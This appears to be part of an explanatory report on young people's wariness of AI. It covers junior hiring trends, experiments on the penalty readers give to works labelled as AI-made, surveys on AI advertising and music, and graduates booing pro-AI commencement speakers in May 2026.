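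The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found declines in hiring among young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Some decline in several countries is therefore plausible, but the cause could differ between them.

### What companies report about junior hiring

Company records can show more directly whether managers hire fewer beginners because of AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied staff at their own company. Junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) recounts.

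These figures are percentages, and the company tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, there were about 42 junior employees at the end for every 21 at the start, so their number roughly doubled even though their share fell. "Junior" also refers to rank, not age.

In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers now put less weight on technical knowledge than on judgement and the ability to work independently, which beginners have had less chance to show.

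Anthropic sells the AI agents that it credits with these changes. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary to customers and investors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), the Guardian reported in October 2026 that Anthropic might go public as early as November, and quoted outside researchers who questioned the staff study's motives and framing. The company also has reason to play down job losses, which could bring regulation and public anger. A finding of fewer hires and few dismissals suits both interests fairly well.

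Few employers resemble Anthropic, where by August 2026 AI agents directed by employees were logging six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a wider range of businesses, drawing on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

The interviews agree with the payroll records, but they covered only Claude's customers, and a manager may find it easier to blame AI for a hiring freeze than to admit that business is slow. A better test would compare the hiring of young people at firms that adopted AI with their hiring at similar firms that didn't. Even then, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn, firms that choose to adopt AI may differ from the others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

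## Experiments that tell people a work was made by AI

Dislike of AI-generated content, like fear for jobs, is a common explanation for young people's wariness of AI. But it is hard to tell from surveys about AI-made advertising or music whether people dislike the work itself or the fact that AI made it. Experiments can separate the two by showing everyone the same story and telling a random half that AI wrote it. That half usually rates the story slightly lower. Yet people who don't know who made a work often can't tell whether AI made it, and in some tests they like the AI-generated work more.

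### How a label experiment works

Everyone in these experiments reads the same text but is randomly assigned a label saying who or what wrote it. Any difference in average ratings must therefore come from the label or from chance. Researchers call the drop in ratings under an AI label a disclosure penalty. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) used only human-written stories and told some readers that AI had written them, so the quality of AI writing could not affect the result.

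Other researchers use both human and AI-generated works and put false labels on some of each. This measures the effect of the label and the effect of the work in one experiment. Suppose readers gave two stories these average ratings out of 7 (the numbers are invented):

| | Label says a person wrote it | Label says AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| AI wrote it | 5.4 | 5.1 |

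The AI label lowers each story's rating by 0.3 points, and under either label the AI-generated story scores 0.4 points higher than the human-written one. If every story were labeled accurately, the human-written story would score 5.0 and the AI-generated one 5.1, and it would look as if readers hardly cared who wrote a story.

Researchers at Villanova University found a similar pattern in a study published in 2026. They had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with a label that was sometimes false, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing a person was the author raised ratings by about 3%. If the two effects add together, an AI story would still score about 3% higher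 on quality than a human one when both are labelled correctly. But the study used only three stories of each kind, so one weak human story could account for much of the difference.

In an earlier experiment, Chu and Liu also swapped the labels on human and AI-generated stories. The AI label made readers less engaged even when a person had written the story, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*.

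### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose only the convenient results afterwards. In most of the experiments, participants read a poem or story generated by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it and others that a person had, then asked them to rate it.

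Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's university. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and averaged 0.24 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who sees the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who sees the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

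The fame of human authors doesn't explain the penalty. The first experiment credited the human version to "a poet", but all the others credited it to a participant in an earlier study, and most readers knew nothing else about that person.

Raj and colleagues spent most of the series looking for ways to make the penalty smaller.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | No consistent difference |
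| Poetry or prose, and emotional tone | No consistent difference |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller penalty for aliens in one experiment, but not when repeated |
| Judging the text as art, or for quality and coherence | Same penalty |
| Reading an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | Changed beliefs about AI but not the penalty |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger penalty in one experiment, no change in three later ones |
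| Describing AI as a tool that a person used | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

The last experiment tested whether the penalty depended on ChatGPT's writing. The researchers gave each of 1,572 people one of five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Ratings fell by 0.39 points when the researchers told readers that AI had written the story, and by the same amount when they told them that a person had written it with AI's help. A novelist who admits to using a chatbot for part of a book may therefore lose about as much goodwill as one who admits that it wrote the whole book.

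*Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early paper by the same three researchers, reported no meaningful effect of the label on short stories. Raj withdrew that paper in June 2024. The later experiments found a penalty for stories, and they are better evidence because far more people took part.

The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and ChatGPT's writing has improved since then. That improvement matters less than it would in a comparison of human and AI writing, because both groups read the same text. Raj told Dolan (2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*) that the research does not show how good AI writing is. But readers' beliefs about AI have probably changed too, which could have increased or reduced the penalty. The participants also came from an online platform whose users tend to be fairly comfortable with technology.

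Because the series compared an AI label with a human label, the gap could be a bonus for human work instead of a penalty for AI work. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argued that it was a bonus in a study of persuasive writing such as advertisements. A newer experiment is evidence for a penalty. According to FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, disclosing AI use in creative work hurt an employee's reputation, but stating that no AI was involved was no better than saying nothing. People seem to have assumed that a person did the work unless told otherwise. If that assumption weakens as AI-generated content spreads, a "made by humans" label could become more valuable.

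### Lower ratings, but similar willingness to pay

Readers can rate a story lower and still want to know how it ends. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* with 654 Americans in December 2024. GPT-4 wrote a story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the others knew it came from ChatGPT.

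The researchers stopped the story partway through. They asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They then picked an amount at random and held people to their answers, so participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, close to the average in Raj and colleagues' experiments. But the two groups offered nearly the same amount of money (a difference of 0.2 cents) and work, and they spent about as long reading. The payment result held even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing.

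This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. If that relationship is causal, a fall of 0.28 in ratings should lower offers by only about

0.28 × 4.8 ≈ 1.3 cents.

The margin of error for the difference in offers was roughly 2 cents, judging by its published p-value of 0.86, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of the expected size. It does rule out a large fall, at least among people who had already started reading. Someone browsing in a bookshop might never open a book with an AI label.

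Similarly, Raj and colleagues asked 864 people to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no significant difference. But Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published titles found that books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones, according to Dan Holloway, news editor of a self-published authors' association. Those books may have sold less because they were worse or less advertised.

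### When people don't know who made the work

In blind tests, people judge works without being told whether AI made them. In 2024, Porter and Machery gave readers ten poems, five by well-known poets and five generated by AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 people who rated the poems without knowing the authors, and found that they rated the AI-generated poems higher. Porter and Machery also found that people were more likely to think a poem was written by a human when it was generated by AI than when a human had written it.

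Tests with newer models have found much the same. The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence and three other established authors each wrote a short story, and ChatGPT 5 generated four on the same subject. According to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, the 964 people who rated the stories were mostly Lawrence's fans. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they rated the AI-generated stories higher on average, and that one of those stories got the highest rating of all. Participants in the Villanova study also couldn't tell which stories were AI-generated, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) tested news articles from six language models on 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish them from human-written ones.

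People do slightly better with pictures. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and 11,123 people guessed which ones a person had made. The typical participant got 60% right. The two pictures people most often named as their favourite were both AI-generated.

Chen and colleagues used the same data to study how liking a picture relates to guessing who made it. They compared each person's guess about their favourite picture with that person's guesses about the other pictures, and with everyone else's guesses about that favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was made by a human when it was their favourite, and the link was about as strong for AI-generated favourites as for human-made ones.

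People may guess that a human made a work because they enjoy it, or enjoy it more because they think a human made it. In the picture test, participants chose a favourite after making all their guesses, so their guesses could have influenced the choice. In the poetry experiment, readers rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were still 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human for each extra point they gave on a seven-point scale. This suggests that liking a poem affects the guess, although some other quality, such as seeming heartfelt, could make readers both like a poem more and credit it to a human.

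Even people who disliked AI art often chose it as their favourite. Among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-generated picture, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. Picking at random would have given 52%. In every opinion group, between 34% and 41% of participants chose an AI-generated picture and believed a person had made it.

This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, someone can dislike a category and still love an exceptional example of it. The AI-generated pictures in the test were also far from typical, since people who make AI art had submitted them. Blind tests like this one show how good selected AI work can be. A teenager can still be right that the AI-generated videos in her feed are slop, because nobody selected those for quality.

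### Why the label lowers ratings

Researchers and readers have suggested that people dislike AI work because it seems to take less effort, has no human experience behind it, harms artists, uses their work unfairly, or is probably bad. Some of these explanations have much more evidence than others.

In three of their experiments, Raj and colleagues asked participants how much effort they thought had gone into the text. The AI label lowered perceived effort, and readers who perceived more effort gave higher ratings. Among readers who perceived the same amount of effort, the label either did not lower ratings or raised them. The same was true in several experiments for how well the author seemed to understand human feelings.

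Authenticity gave the most consistent result. In the eight experiments that measured it, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points on average, and differences in perceived authenticity accounted for 0.292 of those points, or about 89%. But the researchers randomised only the label, and a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic. "Authentic" can also mean little more than "made by a person", which would make the result circular.

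A better test is to change one of these beliefs directly, as the articles about AI's abilities did. They made readers think AI was more capable, but the penalty stayed the same. This counts against the idea that readers mark AI work down because they think AI is bad at writing or at understanding emotion. Readers could still object to AI writing about grief because it has never lost anyone, even if they accept that it describes grief skilfully.

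If readers do mind that an AI hasn't lived the life it describes, the penalty for AI authorship should be smaller for stories about lives that no human author has lived either. Raj and colleagues came close to testing this with stories that had alien characters. The penalty was smaller for those stories in their first experiment, but not when they repeated it.

The evidence on concern about harm to artists comes mainly from what people say. Abel and Johnson asked participants who said they would pay more for human writing to choose one or more reasons. About 81% said human writing was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods, and 32.5% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. These groups made up about 30%, 23% and 12% of all participants. The last option could cover objections to companies training AI on writers' work without permission, but it also covers concerns about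 electricity use.

Neither team tested these moral objections by telling some readers that the AI company had paid every writer whose work it used, or that the AI's human editor earned a full salary, and seeing whether ratings recovered. The penalty for work that a person wrote with AI's help is some evidence that concern for livelihoods is not the main cause, since that writer still has a job. But some readers may see such a writer as a cheat who undercuts others.

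### Is the penalty just prejudice?

People often value a work partly for where it came from, so someone who likes a poem less after learning that AI wrote it isn't necessarily prejudiced, even though the words are the same. A war memoir loses much of its value if the author never went to war, and few people would call a disappointed reader prejudiced. Abel and Johnson make a similar comparison with handmade goods, which sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well.

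If readers simply valued human authorship, an AI label should affect their ratings of authenticity but not of qualities that belong to the text. Authenticity was among the ratings that fell most in Abel and Johnson's experiment, but readers also found the story more predictable when they thought AI had written it, although the plot was identical. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty was no smaller when they told readers to judge the text for quality and coherence. In these cases, the label seems to have distorted people's judgement of the text.

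AI models also favour writing labelled as human. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and a set of AI models judge passages with no labels, true labels and false ones. People favoured a passage by 13.7 percentage points when it was labelled as human-written, and the models did so by 34.3 points. Since the models have no jobs to lose, their bias probably comes from the human writing they were trained on, which would mean that low expectations of AI are common in that writing.

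Still, much of the penalty comes from people who say they prefer human work. Among Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more for human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.5 standard deviations. It made little difference among those who valued the two equally. This looks more like a conscious preference than a bias people would disown. However, the researchers asked about the preference after the ratings, so some participants may have been justifying a low rating they had just given.

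The penalty is therefore probably a real preference that also makes people judge the text unfairly. Neither the preference nor the unfair judgment justifies hiding AI's role. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor argues that audiences can't make an informed choice about art and entertainment when AI-generated works pass as human, and suggests that producers certify how they made each work or that the law require disclosure, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026). Producers have a financial reason to resist, because disclosing AI's role would lower their works' ratings.

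### Does the penalty differ by age?

Few researchers have tested whether an AI label lowers young people's opinion of a work more than older people's, and those who have tested this found no clear difference. Abel and Johnson found that the label's effect did not vary significantly with age, gender, education, reading habits or familiarity with AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans' withdrawn 2023 paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found no evidence that age or education changed the label's effect on ratings of poems. In the full series of 16 experiments, Raj and colleagues found no consistent differences in the effect by participants' demographic traits or familiarity with AI.

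The two smaller tests could have missed a fairly large difference between younger and older readers' penalties. If a fifth of Abel and Johnson's 654 participants were under 30, the margin of error for that difference would be about 0.38 standard deviations. That is larger than the average penalty of 0.28, so the penalty could have been twice as large among young readers as among older ones without the researchers being able to tell. For the 2023 paper, which had about 1,340 participants, the margin would be about 0.27.

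The full series offers a much better test. Its participants were also fairly young, with an average age between 32 and 37 in all but the first experiment. If a third of them were under 30, pooling all the experiments would reduce the margin to about 0.05, small enough to detect a modest difference. A published comparison of the under-30s with everyone else in these data would answer the question for 2023 and 2024.

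These experiments could not settle whether young people in 2026 dislike AI-generated work more than older people do, because they had all ended by December 2024 and most of the rise in concern among young adults came later. Young people's dislike may since have overtaken that of older people, just as their general concern about AI caught up, but no experiment yet supports this. The penalty for work labeled as AI-made is also small and appears among adults in general, so it does not explain well why young people's opinion of AI has worsened more than other people's.

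## AI-made advertising and music: what young audiences say and do

Outside experiments, people come across AI-generated content in advertisements, playlists and social media feeds, often with no label. In surveys, young Americans are more hostile to AI in advertising than older Americans are, an age difference that did not appear in the label experiments. How much young Americans object depends heavily on what the AI does, and about a third of them make AI images or videos themselves.

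### The word "slop"

In the 1700s "slop" meant soft mud. In the 1800s it came to mean food waste and then anything of little value, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). Message-board users apparently began applying it to AI-generated pictures in 2022. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a January 2024 Rolling Stone article and then to two posts on X that May. One post predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as a term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email.

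The programmer Simon Willison picked up that prediction and made the word better known. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), he applied it to material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". He used language models happily and did not think all AI-generated content was slop. A New York Times article soon brought the word to more readers. *Slop* (Bach, 2024) quotes the article's examples, including Google's suggestion of using glue to make cheese stick to a pizza.

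Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI. The American Dialect Society voted for the same word at its annual meeting. In *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, Zimmer (2026) notes that the society had nominated "AI slop" a year earlier, but by 2025 people often left out "AI" because the meaning was clear without it. Oxford University Press chose "slopaganda", meaning low-quality AI-generated propaganda, for 2026. According to Heaton (2026), in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, the word dates from the 1920s and became 14 times as common in a year, though probably from a very low starting point.

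The spread of the word "slop" is poor evidence about young people, since dictionary editors and linguists chose it and people of all ages use it. It also doesn't show that people reject all AI-generated content. Merriam-Webster's definition depends on quality and Willison's on whether anyone checked the material or wanted it, so a person can hate slop and still enjoy a good AI-generated song. Some people, though, use the word for any AI-generated picture, however good. Disliking slop doesn't always stop people from watching it either, since Merriam-Webster's editors remark that people found the slop of 2025 annoying and also "ate it up".

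### What young people think of AI in advertising

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the US trade association for digital advertising, surveyed 505 American consumers aged 16 to 43 and 104 executives at companies that spend at least $1 million a year on media. IAB (2026) reports that 82% of the executives thought these consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of the consumers did.

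That gap of 37 percentage points is up from 32 in the previous edition, from autumn 2024. The samples are too small to support IAB's description of the gap as widening. The earlier edition surveyed 75 executives and 150 people from each generation, according to EMARKETER's *Factors That Would Make US Gen Z vs. Millennial Consumers Pay More* (2024). Even if all the samples had been random, the 5-point change would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

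The gap could also widen without any change in young people's opinions if executives became more optimistic, and there are signs that they did. Agile Brand Guide's *IAB and Sonata* reports that the share of executives using AI in creative work rose from 60% to 83%, and that consumer opinion fell well down their list of worries. Debra Aho Williamson, whose firm Sonata Insights carried out the study with IAB, had expected young people to warm to AI advertisements as they saw more of them, but she told Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026) that "the gap widened." Because the gap also depends on executives' guesses, it can't show how exposure affects young people. Beet.TV's article also describes young consumers as less hostile than executives assume, which is the reverse of the study's finding.

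The difference between the generations is more reliable. Among Gen Z (ages 16 to 27 here), 39% felt negative about AI advertisements, compared with 20% of millennials (ages 28 to 43). If each generation made up half the sample, the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points, so it is very probably real. This 19-point gap compares two generations in a single survey, but a headline on the trade news site PPC Land presented it as a plunge in Gen Z's trust. With equal numbers in each generation, about 30% of all the consumers were negative, fewer than the 45% who were positive.

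Gallup's May 2026 survey with Bentley University is better evidence because it covered adults of all ages and used a randomly recruited panel. Among those aged 18 to 29, 66% took a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope*. The share was 51% at ages 30 to 44, 38% at 45 to 59 and 46% at 60 and over.

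In both surveys, the youngest adults are 15 to 19 points more negative than the next age group, but the share of young people who are negative differs between them. IAB surveyed only people who engage with advertisements, who presumably like advertising more than others do. The questions also differed, with Gallup asking about what businesses do and IAB about the advertisements themselves. Someone can like a commercial and still object that the company didn't pay actors to appear in it.

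Distrust of business, which grew sharply among under-30s in the same Gallup series, may therefore explain part of the age difference. The label experiments could have found no clear difference by age partly because they tested poems and stories, with no company trying to sell anything. EMARKETER suggests instead that young people see more fakes on social media and have learned to suspect manipulation, which is also plausible, but neither survey tests it.

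### Would labels on advertisements help?

IAB argues that advertisers can win trust by disclosing their use of AI. In its survey, 36% of consumers said knowing AI had made an advertisement would make them more likely to buy the product, and 37% said it would make no difference. The other 27% must have been less likely to buy or unsure. These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiments on stories and poems, in which AI labels lowered ratings.

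The respondents may have been comparing an honest company with one that hides its use of AI, which would make disclosure look good. The experiments instead compared an AI label with a human one, which is the comparison a company needs when choosing between an AI-generated advertisement and a conventional one. PPC Land also describes research by the media company Raptive in which people who believed that content was AI-generated were 14% less inclined to consider a purchase. IAB published its survey on the day it launched disclosure rules, so it had a reason to stress the encouraging answers.

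More than half of consumers wanted companies to disclose fully AI-generated advertisements and AI-generated images or video. But 35% also wanted to know about digitally adjusted pictures and 23% about stock photographs, neither of which has to involve AI. Part of the demand for labels is therefore a general wish not to be misled by advertising.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas commercials

In November 2024 Coca-Cola used AI to make three commercials for its Christmas campaign. Viewers and artists attacked them immediately. Alex Hirsch, the creator of the animated series *Gravity Falls*, criticised the company for not employing human artists. Coca-Cola defended the commercials as a meeting of human creativity and technology, and it used AI again for its Christmas advertising in 2025.

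Coca-Cola would probably not have made another AI Christmas commercial if it thought the first had driven many customers away, but this is weak evidence that the backlash did little damage. AI may have saved more money than the complaints cost, or Coca-Cola's managers may have been as optimistic about public opinion as the executives in IAB's survey. Total sales couldn't show the effect of the backlash either, because the company advertises every Christmas and its sales also depend on prices and competitors. A convincing test would be to show the AI commercial in some randomly chosen cities and a conventional one in the others, and compare sales.

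Online anger is a poor measure of how most viewers feel, since people who don't mind a commercial rarely post about it. Williamson thinks young people are especially quick to complain on social media when an image looks wrong to them, which could make them seem more hostile than they are. But Gallup's survey, which doesn't depend on who chooses to comment, still found them the most negative age group.

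It can also be hard to tell whether viewers are angry about AI or about something else. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas commercial in 2025 after heavy criticism. Many viewers found it cynical because it called Christmas the most terrible time of the year, and the same commercial made without AI might have caused some of the same offence.

### What people say about AI-generated music and what they play

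In October 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, including the United States, for the French streaming service Deezer. Participants heard three tracks and tried to identify which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer (2025) reports that 97% failed. Two of the tracks were AI-generated and the third came from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

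The result does not mean that people were wrong about 97% of the songs. If passing required three correct answers, someone who got two right still failed. Tossing a coin for each track would produce three correct answers one time in eight, or 12.5%, so the participants did worse than chance. They could have done so simply by assuming that most music is human. Suppose people can't hear any difference and guess "human" 80% of the time. The chance of judging both AI tracks and the real one correctly is then

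0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 3%,

which matches the result. Three rock tracks also can't show how well people recognise AI music in general.

After the test, 52% felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. Among all participants, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 70% thought such music threatened musicians' livelihoods. Only 11% thought the charts should treat it the same as human music. Deezer already labels AI-generated tracks and has applied for patents on its detection method, so these results favor its business.

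People were less sure that they would avoid AI music themselves. Of the 6,791 participants who used streaming services, 40% said they would skip an AI-generated song without listening, while 66% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. These shares total 106%, so at least 6% gave both answers. They may usually skip AI songs but be willing to try one.

Deezer's own figures show that people play very little of it. In November 2025 about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrived every day, or 34% of all new uploads, but AI tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of streams. Up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, which typically means that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If the fraudulent share was 70%, real listeners accounted for

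0.5% × 0.3 = 0.15%

of all streams, or about one in 670.

Deezer itself helps keep the listening figure low, so the figure doesn't clearly show that listeners reject AI songs. The company keeps AI-generated songs out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so people seldom hear one unless they look for it. Its detector may also miss songs from less common AI tools. The upload figure covers only new tracks, and most new tracks, whether made by AI or people, have to compete with decades of familiar music. The low listening figure is also consistent with the 66% who would try an AI song, since one play each would be a tiny share of the music they stream.

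Some AI-generated songs have found an audience. "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on a Billboard chart of digital country songs in November 2025, the German broadcaster DW reported. Some buyers may not have known that AI made it. In the Deezer survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended an AI-generated song to them, and another 25% were unsure.

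None of this shows whether young listeners differ from older ones. Deezer published its survey results and listening figures for all ages together, and the survey left out teenagers. A streaming company could find out from its own records by comparing how often users of different ages skip a song after seeing an AI label.

### Young people's worries about their own creativity

In Pew's June 2025 survey, most adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and they were more pessimistic about this than the oldest adults. Gallup found that Generation Z had become less likely to expect new ideas from AI. In February 2026, Pew asked people whether using chatbots helps or hurts their own creativity. Gottfried and colleagues give the answers for each whole age group, with people who don't use chatbots counted separately. The last two columns recalculate the answers for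 chatbot users only.

| Age | Helps (%) | Hurts (%) | Neither (%) | Helps, users only (%) | Hurts, users only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 38 | 31 |
| 30–49 | 27 | 14 | 20 | 44 | 23 |
| 50–64 | 20 | 7 | 15 | 48 | 17 |
| 65+ | 10 | 2 | 11 | 43 | 9 |

Adults under 30 were about as likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity as to think they help it. In every other age group, more people thought chatbots help than hurt. Some of the difference arises because few older people use chatbots, but even among users, nearly a third of the youngest thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with about one in eleven of the oldest.

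Pew also asked about productivity and personal relationships, and those answers varied little by age, so young people were not just more negative about everything. Creativity seems to worry them in particular. This may be because many people under 30 are studying or learning a trade. A student who lets a chatbot plan her essays may notice that she has stopped having ideas of her own, while a 60-year-old who asks it for a birthday poem has less to lose. However, the creativity question measures what people believe about themselves, and someone who has heard many warnings about AI and creativity may blame a chatbot for an ordinary lack of ideas.

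### Objections to particular uses

If young people objected to all AI-generated content, they should object about equally to every use of it. Gallup and Bentley asked about three uses of AI in advertising that the business would clearly disclose. Gallup reports that 75% of all adults found the first use in the table acceptable and 53% the second, so at most 25% and 47% called them unacceptable. The figures for young adults come from EMARKETER.

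| Use of AI in advertising | Unacceptable, all adults (%) | Unacceptable, ages 18–29 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming or early drafts | 25 at most | 31 |
| Final text, images or video | 47 at most | 60 |
| Creating people or voices | 62 | 73 |

Young adults were more critical of all three uses, by 6 to about 13 points, but ranked them in the same order as everyone else. The share of young adults who objected varied by 42 points depending on the use. 31% called using AI for brainstorming unacceptable, so at most 31% can object to every use of AI in advertising. A majority opposed AI only when its work reaches the audience, and opposition was strongest when AI imitates a person.

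Deception cannot be the whole reason, because respondents were told that the use of AI would be disclosed. They may have been thinking of the actors and illustrators who would lose work, or they may find artificial people unpleasant to watch. Researchers could separate these two reasons by asking about an AI-generated human and an AI-generated cartoon animal, each replacing a paid performer.

Young people's own use of AI also suggests that they don't object to all AI-generated content. Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of adults under 30 use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. A third of adults under 30 also use them for fun or entertainment. Some of these users probably dislike AI advertising, since 73% of young adults found AI-generated people or voices in advertisements unacceptable. The 73% and 34% add up to 107%, so if both surveys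 are accurate, at least 7% of young adults hold that view and also make AI images or videos. They can consistently do both, because a student who makes a silly picture for her friends isn't selling anything and probably wouldn't have paid an artist to draw it.

Adults aged 30 to 49 are the closest to under-30s in their habits, and 34% of them also make or edit images or videos with chatbots. Yet the younger group was more likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity, and Gallup found people under 30 more hostile to AI advertising than those aged 30 to 44. People who make AI content can therefore have quite different opinions of it.

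In Pew's survey, 15% of adults under 30 got news from chatbots, compared with 8% of people aged 65 and over. But far more young people use chatbots for any purpose. Among chatbot users, the youngest group was less likely to get news this way, at about 23% compared with about 35% of the oldest. Pew did not ask how respondents would feel about a newspaper publishing AI-written articles. Young adults do read AI-generated text when they come across it. 72% said they ever read the AI summaries above search results, compared with 38% of the oldest group.

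Fortune (2023) described a report by the newsletter writer Dan Frommer in which roughly half of Gen Z and millennials thought an image made by an AI tool from a person's instructions could be art. The tools were new then and "slop" was not yet a common word, so some may have changed their minds. Someone can also believe AI can produce art and still object when a company uses it to replace an actor.

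## Graduates who booed talk of AI in May 2026

In May 2026, graduating students at several American colleges booed speakers who praised AI. Clips of the boos spread widely online, and reporters asked graduates why they objected. Their answers are more detailed than poll responses, but they come from a few people at a few ceremonies. At one of those ceremonies, the booing began before the speaker mentioned AI.

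### Four ceremonies in eight days

On 8 May, Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the property developer Tavistock, spoke to arts, humanities and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida (UCF). Knight News reported that she talked about Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and praised the arts without incident. Then she called the rise of AI "the next industrial revolution", and the graduates booed. Caulfield turned round to ask what had happened, and someone shouted "AI SUCKS!", according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. The crowd cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in their lives a few years earlier, and jeered when she turned to what it can do now. "Oh, I love it. Passion," she replied, according to Orlando Weekly.

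The next day, Scott Borchetta, the founder of Big Machine Records, spoke at Middle Tennessee State University, whose media college is named after him. He said AI was "rewriting production as we sit here". When the graduates booed, he told them to "deal with it" and then to "do something about it", because AI was a tool they could make work for them (Michigan Public, *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers*, 2026). He also suggested that some of their early coursework might already be obsolete, 92.9 NIN reported. But he reassured them that great storytelling was still the most valuable commodity and that AI would not change that, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech*.

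Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, addressed about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona on 15 May. As the booing grew, he said he could hear them and understood their fear that "the machines are coming" and jobs are disappearing, according to KSL's *Graduates are booing pep talks on AI at college commencements*. He argued that graduates could still help shape AI. But Axios' *The new college graduation ritual* (2026) reports that he compared it to a rocket ship and said they should accept any seat on it.

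On the same day, an AI system reading out names at Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, fell out of step with the graduates crossing the stage. Phoenix New Times reported that it skipped dozens of names, while Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported that it skipped or mixed up hundreds. The crowd booed when the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, explained that the reader was a new AI system, and booed again when she said the graduates couldn't cross the stage a second time but had at least had their pictures taken. A few minutes later she relented, and a person read the names, though some families were already leaving. These boos are weak evidence of hostility to AI, since graduates would probably have booed any machine that spoiled their ceremony.

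### Jobs, creative work and inevitability

Graduates most often mentioned jobs. Sami Wargo, who had just finished a degree in digital media at Marquette University in Milwaukee, had applied for around 30 jobs without success, KSL reported. Many of the ads asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", and she didn't know what that meant because most of her classes had banned AI. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, told NPR that she had noticed fewer internships and entry-level jobs.

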